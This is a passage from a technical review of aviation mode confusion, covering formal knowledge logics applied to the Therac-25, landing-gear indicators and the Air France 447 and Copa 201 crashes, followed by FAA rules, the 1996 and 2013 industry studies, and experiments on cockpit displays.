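Moses and Shamo applied Corollary 2 to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of those accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine kept the old values, but the screen showed the corrected data and a "ready" status, just as it did when the machine had accepted a correction. Moses and Shamo proved that no set of rules could be adequate for this design. They proposed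 a signal that would appear only after the machine had processed the new data, and showed that an operator's knowledge could then be both sound and adequate.

These proofs hold only if the model includes everything the operator can observe or remember. The model of the Therac-25 operator includes what is on the screen but not how fast the operator typed. An operator who knew about the fault could have avoided it by making corrections slowly. Similarly, a pilot with the two-reading gear indicator could time the gear. If the gear normally takes 10 seconds to come down, after 20 seconds the pilot can rule out gear that is still moving normally. But the pilot cannot rule out a leg that has jammed halfway, which is the case that matters most. Training could therefore reduce the danger of this indicator but not eliminate that danger.

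Degani and Heymann had made a similar argument about one airliner's altitude capture mode. Corollary 2 generalizes it, so a designer can show that every possible manual would fail, instead of examining just one.

### Extending the example to a lamp that may burn out

The gear indicator in the example always works. Moses and Shamo mentioned an unreliable warning light for a car's brake fluid but did not analyze a gear lamp that can fail. The following extension, which is not theirs, applies their method to the kind of lamp that misled the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401.

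The green lamp should light when the nose leg is down and locked. Its bulb may have burned out, and the crew can test it by pressing a button.

| Nose leg | Bulb | Lamp | Lamp during the bulb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Works | Lit | Lit |
| Locked | Burned out | Dark | Dark |
| Not locked | Works | Dark | Lit |
| Not locked | Burned out | Dark | Dark |

If the lamp is lit, only one state is possible, so the pilot knows that the leg is locked. If it is dark, three states are possible and the leg is locked in only one of them, so the pilot doesn't know whether it is locked. The Flight 401 crew were in this position, with a locked leg and two burned-out bulbs.

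If a dark lamp lights during the bulb test, the pilot knows that the bulb works and the leg is not locked. If it stays dark, the pilot learns that the bulb has failed but nothing about the leg. To check the leg, the crew then need another source, such as the L-1011's optical sight or a red lamp that lights when the leg is not locked. If the red lamp can also burn out, two dark lamps still leave open whether the leg is locked.

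The green lamp fails the adequacy test, as the two-reading indicator did, but it is much less dangerous. A crew that always treats a dark lamp as a sign of danger will sometimes be wrong, which usually wastes time and fuel. The two tests do not distinguish between a display that can lead a crew to land on unlocked gear and one that can lead it to delay a safe landing.

This logic also has no degrees of knowledge. If a dirty switch can light the lamp when the leg is unlocked, a pilot who sees a lit lamp no longer knows that the leg is locked. Every instrument can fail, so a researcher who included every failure would find that pilots knew almost nothing about their aircraft. The researcher has to leave some failures out, and engineers normally use probability to decide which. Suppose the nose leg fails to lock on one approach in 10,000 and the bulb is dead on one in 1,000. Then the leg is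 unlocked in about one of every 11 cases where the lamp is dark. An airline could use that number to choose a procedure, but K cannot express it.

### The assumption that pilots notice and understand their displays

Moses and Shamo assumed that displays were noticeable and clear enough for the task, and that operators drew conclusions instantly. The eye-tracking experiments give good reason to doubt both assumptions. In the Boeing 747 study, the label VNAV ALT distinguished the wrong mode from the right one, so the display passed their kind of test for that task. Most pilots still failed to correct the mode in time, including some who had looked at the label.

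This objection affects only the positive results. If the method finds a display adequate, an attentive pilot who knows the rules could recognize every bad state, but real pilots may not. A finding that the display is inadequate also holds for inattentive pilots, because they cannot learn more from it than attentive ones.

The paper reports no test with pilots or analysis of a complete cockpit system. Its examples are small, and investigators had already found the Therac-25's faults. Moses and Shamo named flight decks as a future test of the method. They also wanted the method to represent belief separately from knowledge, as Ahrenbach's logic does.

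### Ahrenbach's inference from an unsafe action

The gear examples show what a pilot can know from a display. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2017) instead inferred from a pilot's action what the pilot must have failed to know. The paper extended an earlier logic by Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe of NASA.

It uses B(p) for "the pilot believes that p". Each action has a safety condition, which says what must be true for the action to be safe. The argument needs these assumptions:

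- Pilots know only what is true, and they believe everything they know.
- A pilot who believes something also believes that he or she knows it.
- A pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite.
- Pilots perform an action only if they believe that it is safe.

Now suppose a pilot does something unsafe. Let s be the statement that the action's safety condition holds, which in this case is false.

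| Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| B(s) | The pilot acted, so the pilot believed that it was safe |
| not K(s) | s is false, and nobody can know something false |
| B(K(s)) | The pilot believes s, and so believes that he or she knows it |
| not B(not K(s)) | The pilot cannot also believe the opposite |
| not K(not K(s)) | Pilots believe everything they know, so what they don't believe they don't know |

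The pilot therefore does not know that the action is safe, and is unaware of not knowing. The pilot lacks negative introspection, the awareness that one does not know something.

Under Moses and Shamo's definition of K, anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it, a property called negative introspection. For example, a pilot who sees a dark gear lamp can list the possible states and see that the leg is down in some but not in others, so the pilot knows that they do not know its position. Ahrenbach had to use a weaker kind of knowledge to describe pilots who are wrong without suspecting it.

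Conversely, under these assumptions, pilots who knew that they did not know an action was safe would not perform it. They could therefore avoid an accident without knowing what was wrong. For example, if two attitude indicators disagree, a pilot may not know which way the aircraft is banking but still know not to roll it sharply. Ahrenbach proved that pilots who know an action is unsafe always have this awareness, but that they can also have it without knowing the action is unsafe.

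### Air France Flight 447 and Copa Airlines Flight 201

Ahrenbach applied the logic to the moment when the pilot flying Air France Flight 447 pulled the nose up after the airspeed readings became unreliable. The model contains the control law, three airspeed readings and the pilot's input. The left and backup readings were far too low. The recorder did not store the right-hand reading, so Ahrenbach assumed it correctly showed cruising speed.

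The safety condition for a hard nose-up command required the aircraft to be in normal law, which protects against a stall, and all the readings to show cruising speed. Neither was true. Ahrenbach used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the pilot did not know that the condition held and did not know that they lacked this knowledge. Ahrenbach also used Coq to verify the general result for any unsafe action.

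A second case was Copa Airlines Flight 201, which left Panama City for Cali in June 1992. According to Ahrenbach, faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator falsely show a left bank. The captain responded by rolling the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive.

A backup indicator was working correctly. Investigators believed the captain had tried to show its readings on the captain's display. But the training material was out of date, and the switch sent the captain's faulty readings to the copilot's display instead. The aircraft crashed in the jungle about 29 minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

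In the logic, a hard roll to the right is safe only if the backup indicator also shows a left bank. The backup did not show one, so the conclusion, as for Air France, is that the captain did not know that the backup agreed and did not know that this knowledge was missing. Ahrenbach also applied the argument to Asiana Flight 214, at the moment the pilot lowered the nose.

The Copa case fits the assumptions fairly well, since a pilot who sees a steep left bank has an obvious reason to roll right. The captain's use of the switch complicates this, because a pilot who turns to the backup's readings may already suspect that something is wrong, and so not be entirely unaware of the gap. The short proof leaves out the order of events, which matters here.

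### Whether an action shows what a pilot believed

The weakest assumption is that pilots act only when they believe the action is safe, because it rules out slips. The logic implies that the first officer at Nagoya believed go-around was safe when he pulled the go lever, but he pulled it by accident. The captain of Flight 401, who may have released altitude hold by leaning on the control wheel, probably had no belief about the action either.

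The assumption also rules out pilots who knowingly take a risk. A crew running out of fuel may land without being sure the nose leg has locked, because every alternative is worse. A researcher could redefine "safe" to mean "safer than the alternatives", but would then need to know which alternatives the crew had considered.

Finally, the method needs an action to start from, but in several accidents involving thrust modes the important error was inaction. The crew of Flight 1951 left the engines at idle while the speed fell, which might mean they believed it was safe or had not thought about it.

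The Air France case depends heavily on this assumption. Ahrenbach wrote that a mistaken belief in normal law was "the only explanation" for the aggressive nose-up commands. The BEA's final report, however, listed several possible explanations. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary describes the startled pilot as pitching the nose up "inadvertently" while leveling the wings in turbulence. If that is right, the first input was a slip and is not evidence of what the pilot believed about the control law.

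The safety condition causes another problem because it includes the airspeed readings. Shortly after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds and then mentioned alternate law, but the nose-up inputs continued. The logic implies that the pilot flying still believed that all the readings agreed and that normal law was active. This is possible if the pilot flying did not take in these remarks, but the inputs alone are poor evidence for that belief.

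### A second team repeats the proof

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined the earlier logic by Ahrenbach and Goodloe. The report, which Rushby co-wrote, was a study for NASA by Honeywell and the research institute SRI International. They repeated the central proof in a different proof checker and found it valid. Their objections concerned what the symbols meant and how much the result explained.

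The earlier logic did not connect an action with the fact that made it safe. One of its examples was Air India Flight 855, whose captain banked steeply to the left because a faulty indicator showed a right bank. Alves and colleagues pointed out that the proof would work equally well if the false statement about the bank were replaced with "today is Christmas Day". The conclusion would then be that the plane crashed because the captain failed to realize that he did not know the date. Ahrenbach's 2017 version largely avoids this problem because each action has its own safety condition. But a researcher still has to write that condition, and the relevance of the conclusion depends on how relevant the condition is.

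They also found it contrived to leave negative introspection out of the axioms and then blame accidents on the lack of it. This criticism is partly unfair, because adding negative introspection would make the logic useless. Combined with the logic's unusual assumption that believing something means believing that you know it, negative introspection would make every belief true, so no pilot could ever be mistaken. Alves and colleagues derived this result themselves and traced the problem to that assumption.

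Their simplest and strongest objection is that the same axioms show that the Air India captain held a false belief, which explains the turn more directly. In this logic, every false belief comes with a lack of negative introspection, as the table of deductions above shows for s. Finding that lack in several accidents therefore reveals no shared cause beyond someone being wrong.

Two crashes in the earlier paper also fit badly, because the pilots had the awareness that is supposed to prevent such accidents. Aeroperú Flight 603 took off with tape over its static ports, the openings that supply outside air pressure to the altimeters and airspeed indicators. Birgenair Flight 301 took off with a blocked pitot tube. Alves and colleagues wrote that the pilots in both cases knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly the aircraft safely without the missing data.

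They concluded that the approach was "not promising" and sketched an alternative based on Rushby's state machines. One machine represented the aircraft. Another represented the pilot, whose beliefs about the autopilot and the stall protection could differ from the facts. A simplified version of the Air France flight produced a stall in four steps:

1. The probes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects, and the stall protection is lost.
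2. The instruments begin to disagree. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls.

This model also assumes that a false belief leads the pilot to pull back, so it is no better as evidence of what happened on Flight 447. Its more modest purpose is to search a design for dangerous combinations of facts and beliefs before anyone flies it. Alves and colleagues considered both approaches too preliminary to adopt or reject.

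### The proposed real-time monitor

Ahrenbach wanted to build the logic into the cockpit. A computer would check whether each control input met its safety condition. If it did not, the computer would infer which readings the pilot had missed, then dim or remove less important information until the pilot corrected the input. The University of Missouri master's thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* had also suggested a general way to reduce such errors but had not fully explored it.

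In 2017 Ahrenbach wrote that a prototype was under construction. No account of a finished version seems to have been published, and there is no evidence that pilots ever tried it.

Such a monitor would have to detect the true state of the aircraft, but accidents of this kind often begin with a false reading. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, and the pilots were right to keep raising it. A monitor that relied on this sensor would have registered that the pilots had missed something and dimmed the instruments that could have shown otherwise. A monitor that compared several sensors would do better, but it could then simply report the disagreement.

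It is also unclear what the inference about knowledge would add. The computer would detect the danger by comparing the input with the safety condition, and would use the same condition to choose which readings to emphasize, without needing to work out what the pilot believed. Alves and colleagues similarly thought that automation should remove the source of a false belief, for example by diagnosing a faulty instrument, or challenge the unsafe action itself.

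NASA has flown simpler monitors that check the state of the vehicle but do not infer what its pilot knows. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes software on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The software was written with Copilot, a tool for generating monitoring programs. Goodloe co-wrote the paper's earlier version, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023).

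## Rules, displays and training, 1996 to 2026

Regulators, manufacturers and airlines have been trying to reduce mode confusion since the 1990s. In 1996 an FAA team recommended changes to rules, displays and training. In 2013 a group from government and industry reported on how well those changes had worked.

### The FAA team's findings in 1996

After the Nagoya crash of 1994, the FAA formed a team with members from the FAA, NASA and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, and advisers from three universities. The team studied airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and published its conclusions in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

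The accident rate for airline jets had stayed at two or three per million departures for 20 years. The team thought such figures were often too coarse to show what might cause the next crash, so it also examined incidents, pilots' confidential reports, research and training difficulties, and met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. People at these meetings raised concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type in the study, so the problem was unlikely to lie only in one manufacturer's design. The meetings could not show how often pilots were confused.

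The team traced some of the trouble to the displays. Mode labels were much less conspicuous than the indications of speed, altitude and attitude, and with the autopilot on, pilots were often looking elsewhere when a label changed. On some aircraft, a mode button lit up when a pilot pressed it, whether or not the mode had engaged. Some pilots relied on these buttons instead of the annunciator.

Other problems came from how the modes worked. In September 1994, a Tarom Airbus A310 near Paris-Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, which caused an indirect mode change that contributed to a stall. On Boeing aircraft, when VNAV PTH changed to VNAV SPD, the aircraft would leave its programmed path and probably miss its next altitude limit, but only the last three letters of the label changed. Aircraft types also differed in how they flew the same route. Between two points with different altitude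 limits, one type might descend in a straight line, while another stayed at the first altitude until it could descend to the second with its engines at idle.

Most people who spoke to the team agreed there were too many modes. For a descent alone, a pilot could choose vertical speed, flight level change, flight-path angle or either of two VNAV modes. No airline that commented used or needed every mode, but each mode had at least one airline that wanted it.

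The team rejected a suggestion to stop displaying brief automatic states such as altitude capture, because an aircraft can respond differently to its pilot in those states. Removing the labels would have simplified the display without simplifying that behavior. The MD-88 captain who accidentally canceled a level-off by turning the vertical speed wheel had encountered this difference.

The team made 51 recommendations. It warned that treating any problem in isolation would fail, because weaknesses in design, training, regulation and air traffic control were connected.

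### What the certification rules require

The FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977) had already required every flight director to show its current mode by some means other than the position of the selector switch, as the NTSB had asked after the crash of Delta Flight 723.

In 2006 the FAA moved this requirement into a new version of its autopilot rule, which the 1996 team had asked it to update. The current text, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, also requires manufacturers to group controls and indications logically, make the indications visible to both pilots in all expected lighting, and design the whole system to minimize confusion about its behavior.

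Some other requirements address hazards from earlier accidents. An autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as the Airbus autopilots did at Moscow and Nagoya. The aircraft must also have a way to keep its speed from going too far outside the normal range.

The rule requires a caution when the autothrottle disconnects, but only an indication of the new mode when it changes mode. On Asiana Flight 214, the autothrottle stayed on but changed to HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed. The 777 already had the indication that the rule requires for such a change. The requirement about speed would probably have been more useful to that crew, because it does not depend on anyone reading a label.

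A second rule covers all the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The FAA adopted it in May 2013 to reduce design-related errors and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make (FAA, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, 2013). Under the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, a manufacturer must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the equipment. Information must be clear and unambiguous, and the equipment must behave predictably. If safety depends on pilots knowing the effects of their actions, the design must make them aware of those effects. EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1302, has almost the same wording.

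Some older designs would be hard to defend under this second rule. For example, the 737 used the label RETARD for two modes, and one window on the A320 could show either "-3.3" or "-33".

But the rule sets no numerical standard, such as how many pilots must understand a label or how quickly. Its effect therefore depends on how realistically the manufacturer tests the design and how well the regulator checks the results. Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS, for example, left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would set off.

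Both rules apply when a manufacturer seeks approval for a design, so they did not require airlines to replace the displays in aircraft already flying. The crash of Asiana 214, two months after the FAA adopted the second rule, involved an aircraft type in service since the 1990s.

### How much had changed by 2013

A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Nadine Sarter and David Woods, later updated the 1996 study. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) used more systematic evidence:

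- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide since the 1996 report
- 734 confidential reports to NASA from 2001 to 2007
- records that trained observers made during 9,155 ordinary airline flights
- interviews with 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organization

By then, manufacturers had changed some new cockpits so that selected targets or modes appeared only on the primary flight display, which gave pilots a reason to look there instead of at the mode control panel. Many airlines taught mode awareness more thoroughly. Some also required pilots to call out every mode change, though other airlines found this burdensome and possibly distracting.

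The group judged these measures "only partially successful". Mode selection errors had featured in seven of the 26 accidents, or 27 percent. That figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent exact confidence interval of about 12 to 48 percent. The group had chosen accidents that involved managing the flight path, so the figure doesn't apply to all airline accidents. It also can't be used to tell whether mode errors had become less common since 1996, because the two studies used different evidence.

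The group included only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009, so its conclusion that mode confusion persisted did not depend on Turkish 1951, Air France 447 or Asiana 214.

It also checked what had become of the recommendations from 1996.

| Recommendation in 1996 | Status in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Update the autopilot rule | Completed |
| Check new cockpits for designs that could induce errors | New rule and guidance published |
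| Develop better ways to make crews aware of terrain | Completed, with mandatory terrain warning systems |
| Improve crews' understanding of modes and airspeed | Some guidance published, but improvements still needed |
| Standardize mode names, displays and selectors | Not really addressed for airliners |
| Create more incentives for safer design and training | Limited |

Terrain warnings were among the clearest successes. The group credited them, along with approaches that give vertical guidance, with significantly reducing the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground. A terrain warning can help a crew that doesn't know why the aircraft is too low, whether they selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute by mistake or misread a chart. But it doesn't clear up the confusion, and it is little help to a crew that is on the right path to a runway but losing speed.

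The same approach was harder to apply to the flight management system, because a wrong instruction could look right. One airline described an aircraft type on which pilots could not correctly program a common instruction to reach a given altitude by a certain point during cruise. The computer accepted the entry in the usual format, and the display looked right at a glance, but the guidance that followed was incorrect.

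The group found that regulators had improved their knowledge of human performance but still had less expertise than they needed. It also acknowledged that the low accident rate made further safety changes hard to justify on cost. Changes to mode displays are especially hard to justify because most mode errors cause no accident, and a manufacturer cannot easily show how many crashes a better label would prevent.

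### Crews that planned for the next mode

The cockpit observers sometimes wrote accounts of what they saw. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group received more than 2,200 of these accounts, from flights on which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as outstanding or as poor to marginal.

During takeoff and climb, problems with mode selection and problems with the flight management computer each appeared in just over 40 percent of poor ratings. Mode problems were about twice as likely to have a bad result, such as straying from the intended altitude. Crews' misuse of vertical speed and VNAV modes accounted for about a fifth of all bad results in that phase. During descent and landing, a lack of knowledge appeared in nearly 40 percent of poor ratings and was connected with more than half of the bad results.

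Following procedures did not completely protect crews from mode confusion. Some called out the correct modes and cross-checked them but still became confused. The crews that avoided confusion generally anticipated what the automation would do, using knowledge and briefings beyond what their procedures required. For example, one crew wanted to pass directly over a point on its route and knew that the computer would start the turn early, so the pilots selected heading mode instead.

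This fits the Boeing 747 experiment in which nine pilots looked at the label VNAV ALT and did nothing about it. Calling out the label would probably not have helped most of them.

The accounts are weaker evidence that anticipation caused the better results. The observers knew how each flight had turned out when they rated it, and the group compared only the best and worst ratings, without statistical tests. Crews that anticipated well may also have had more experience or easier flights. Observers also often rated a crew's work before takeoff as outstanding when the crew had merely followed procedures.

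Monitoring seems to have been less closely connected with errors than one might expect. Observers rated it as poor or marginal on 49 percent of flights with a recorded automation error and on 36 percent of flights without one. The figure was 62 percent where the crew mismanaged the error and it led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. These differences are consistent with monitoring helping crews catch their mistakes, but a crew could also monitor badly without an observer recording any automation error.

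In 1998, a committee of the US airlines' trade association called for near-term action to prevent common mode errors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By 2013, several airlines had told the working group that their efforts to improve training had gone too far, and that their pilots had concentrated on naming modes at the expense of watching what the aircraft was doing.

The group therefore recommended that airlines organize their policies around managing the flight path. Under such a policy, pilots are always responsible for the path, whether they or the autopilot are steering. The airline identifies good opportunities for flying by hand and encourages crews to tell controllers when they cannot comply with an instruction. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, later unanimously adopted *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures*.

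The difference matters when a pilot can read a label but does not understand it. The Asiana crew did not need to know what HOLD meant to see that the airspeed was falling below its target. But the flight path does not show a problem that has not yet affected it, such as the wrong mode in the 747 experiment.

### Marking the values that the automation controls

A better display could make some of this reasoning unnecessary. On a Boeing 777, a pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling the airspeed has to combine several labels:

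1. Read the autothrottle label. If it is SPD, the autothrottle is controlling the speed.
2. If it is HOLD or THR, the autothrottle is on but is not controlling the speed, so read the vertical mode.
3. If that mode is FLCH SPD or VNAV SPD, the elevators should be holding the speed, so check that the autopilot is engaged. If it is not, the pilot has to hold the speed by hand.

Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler indication in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*. They drew a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it, and kept the usual labels at the top of the display.

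Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience watched a recorded 777 approach to London Gatwick, once with the borders and once without. They had to call out every change of 10 knots or 100 feet and every change on the annunciator. The approach included mode changes they were unlikely to expect. For example, the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft later stopped following the landing beams.

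On average, participants called out 3.5 mode changes with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the borders, a difference of 1.3 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.8). The approach contained six label changes, so if Li and colleagues counted each one separately, detection rose from 58 to 80 percent. Participants also rated the task as less mentally demanding with the borders, at 51 instead of 58.

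This is good evidence that the borders made changes easier to notice in the laboratory. But the participants knew to look for changes and did not have to explain what the changes meant. Pilots on a long flight see few unexpected changes and have other work to do. Li and colleagues also recognized that a conspicuous border could distract pilots from something more important.

On Asiana 214, the border around the airspeed would have disappeared when the autothrottle changed to HOLD with the autopilot off. The crew would still have had to notice that it was gone, and pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment were poor at noticing when the glideslope symbols vanished. A warning that appeared when no automatic system was controlling the speed might work better, though it would also appear whenever pilots deliberately chose to control the speed themselves.

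An earlier trial of the same borders, with 12 pilots and eight aerospace professionals, also found lower workload. But the benefit varied between scenarios, and the ordinary display worked well enough when there was little to do. The professional pilots strongly opposed having mode changes announced aloud.

Researchers have also tried moving the annunciator to the left end of the mode control panel, where pilots often look for mode information. Nine people flew a simulated Boeing 747 approach with the annunciator in its usual place, and ten flew with it in the new one. Looks at the annunciator averaged 337 milliseconds in the usual place and 279 in the new one. The difference of 59 milliseconds is smaller than its standard error of about 68, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference were real, a shorter look could mean either that someone understood the annunciator quickly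 or that they paid less attention to it.

Neither display would have shown the MD-88 captain that turning the wheel would cancel the level-off. Borders and better positions help pilots see the current state, but not the effect of their next input.

### More hand flying or simpler modes

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's first recommendation was to improve pilots' manual flying skills. Investigators had found pilots out of the control loop in more than half of the accidents the group reviewed, and overconfident in the automation in about a quarter. Some pilots said they lacked confidence in their own flying and did not always get a chance to practice. Airlines' policies often favored automation because it flew more precisely and reduced workload.

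Practice would most directly help a crew that has to take over suddenly, like the pilots of Air France 447. It could also make pilots more willing to switch off a mode they do not understand. Switching it off is useful even if they never work out what went wrong, as the French investigators argued about Nagoya.

But pilots flying by hand can still confuse modes if part of the automation stays on. The pilots at Bangalore and San Francisco were steering by hand while the autothrust or autothrottle was in a mode that did not hold their speed. The 1996 team had asked for clear guidance on such combinations. An airline that wants its pilots to practice manual flying therefore has to specify whether they should also control thrust manually.

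When pilots choose to fly by hand also matters. In about 15 percent of the poorly rated takeoffs and climbs, the pilot did so at a bad moment, and roughly a third of those cases led to problems such as extra workload or a missed altitude. In 17 percent of the outstanding takeoffs and climbs, observers praised the crew for engaging the autopilot early. More hand-flying practice is easier to justify on a quiet departure than on a busy one. New routes that require very precise flying may also leave fewer opportunities for it.

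Airlines can also teach the modes better. In October 2004 a Pinnacle Airlines crew climbed in vertical speed mode to 41,000 feet, where their aircraft had dangerously little speed. The NTSB called this a misuse of automation. Pilots who understand that this mode holds the rate of climb, even when the engines cannot maintain the airspeed, have a good reason to choose another mode at high altitude. Airlines can start this training without modifying their aircraft, but mode errors continued after many airlines had increased it.

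The case for simpler modes is that pilots would have less to learn and remember. Degani and Heymann showed that, with the display pilots had, no manual could let them predict what one autopilot's altitude capture logic would do. Javaux's theory also suggests that pilots forget exceptions they rarely meet, however well they learned them. A design without those exceptions would protect pilots even if they had forgotten their training.

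However, most of this evidence comes from analysis and simulators rather than from comparisons of airline fleets with simpler and more complicated modes. Pilots may also act on old habits while they adjust to a new design. Allowing each airline to disable the modes it did not want would reduce the number of modes but make aircraft of the same type less alike. The pilots of Delta 723 had moved between similar DC-9s on which the same switch position selected different modes.

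Changing how a mode behaves can be more useful than removing it. If the 777's autothrottle had been able to add power in HOLD, the Asiana crew would not have needed to remember that its low-speed protection did not work in that mode. Misunderstanding the mode would then have been less dangerous.

The working group wanted better training and procedures in the near term and fewer, simpler modes in the longer term. That order makes sense for aircraft already in service, which airlines cannot easily redesign. The case for delaying changes to new aircraft is weaker, because the 1996 team had identified the number and complexity of modes as a problem 17 years earlier.

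### Touchscreens and voice commands

In August 2026 the FAA published draft guidance on the human factors of newer cockpit controls, including touchscreens and voice commands (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*). Two months earlier it had proposed a broader update to Part 25, the set of standards that includes the two rules on mode displays and crew equipment. The update would write frequently used approvals into the standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*).

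Touchscreens could again make it hard for pilots to tell controls apart by touch, a problem Chapanis had solved with shaped knobs. A pilot can recognize a wheel-shaped gear lever by touch, but every button on a flat screen feels the same. The same spot on the screen can also do different things on different pages, so the page is a kind of mode, and a pilot who is wrong about which page is open can make a mode error.

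Voice commands avoid reaching for the wrong control, but they can still be ambiguous. "Descend at three point three" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute, the two values that the Strasbourg crew may have confused. A system that repeated the command with its unit before acting would give the pilots a chance to catch the error, provided they listened.
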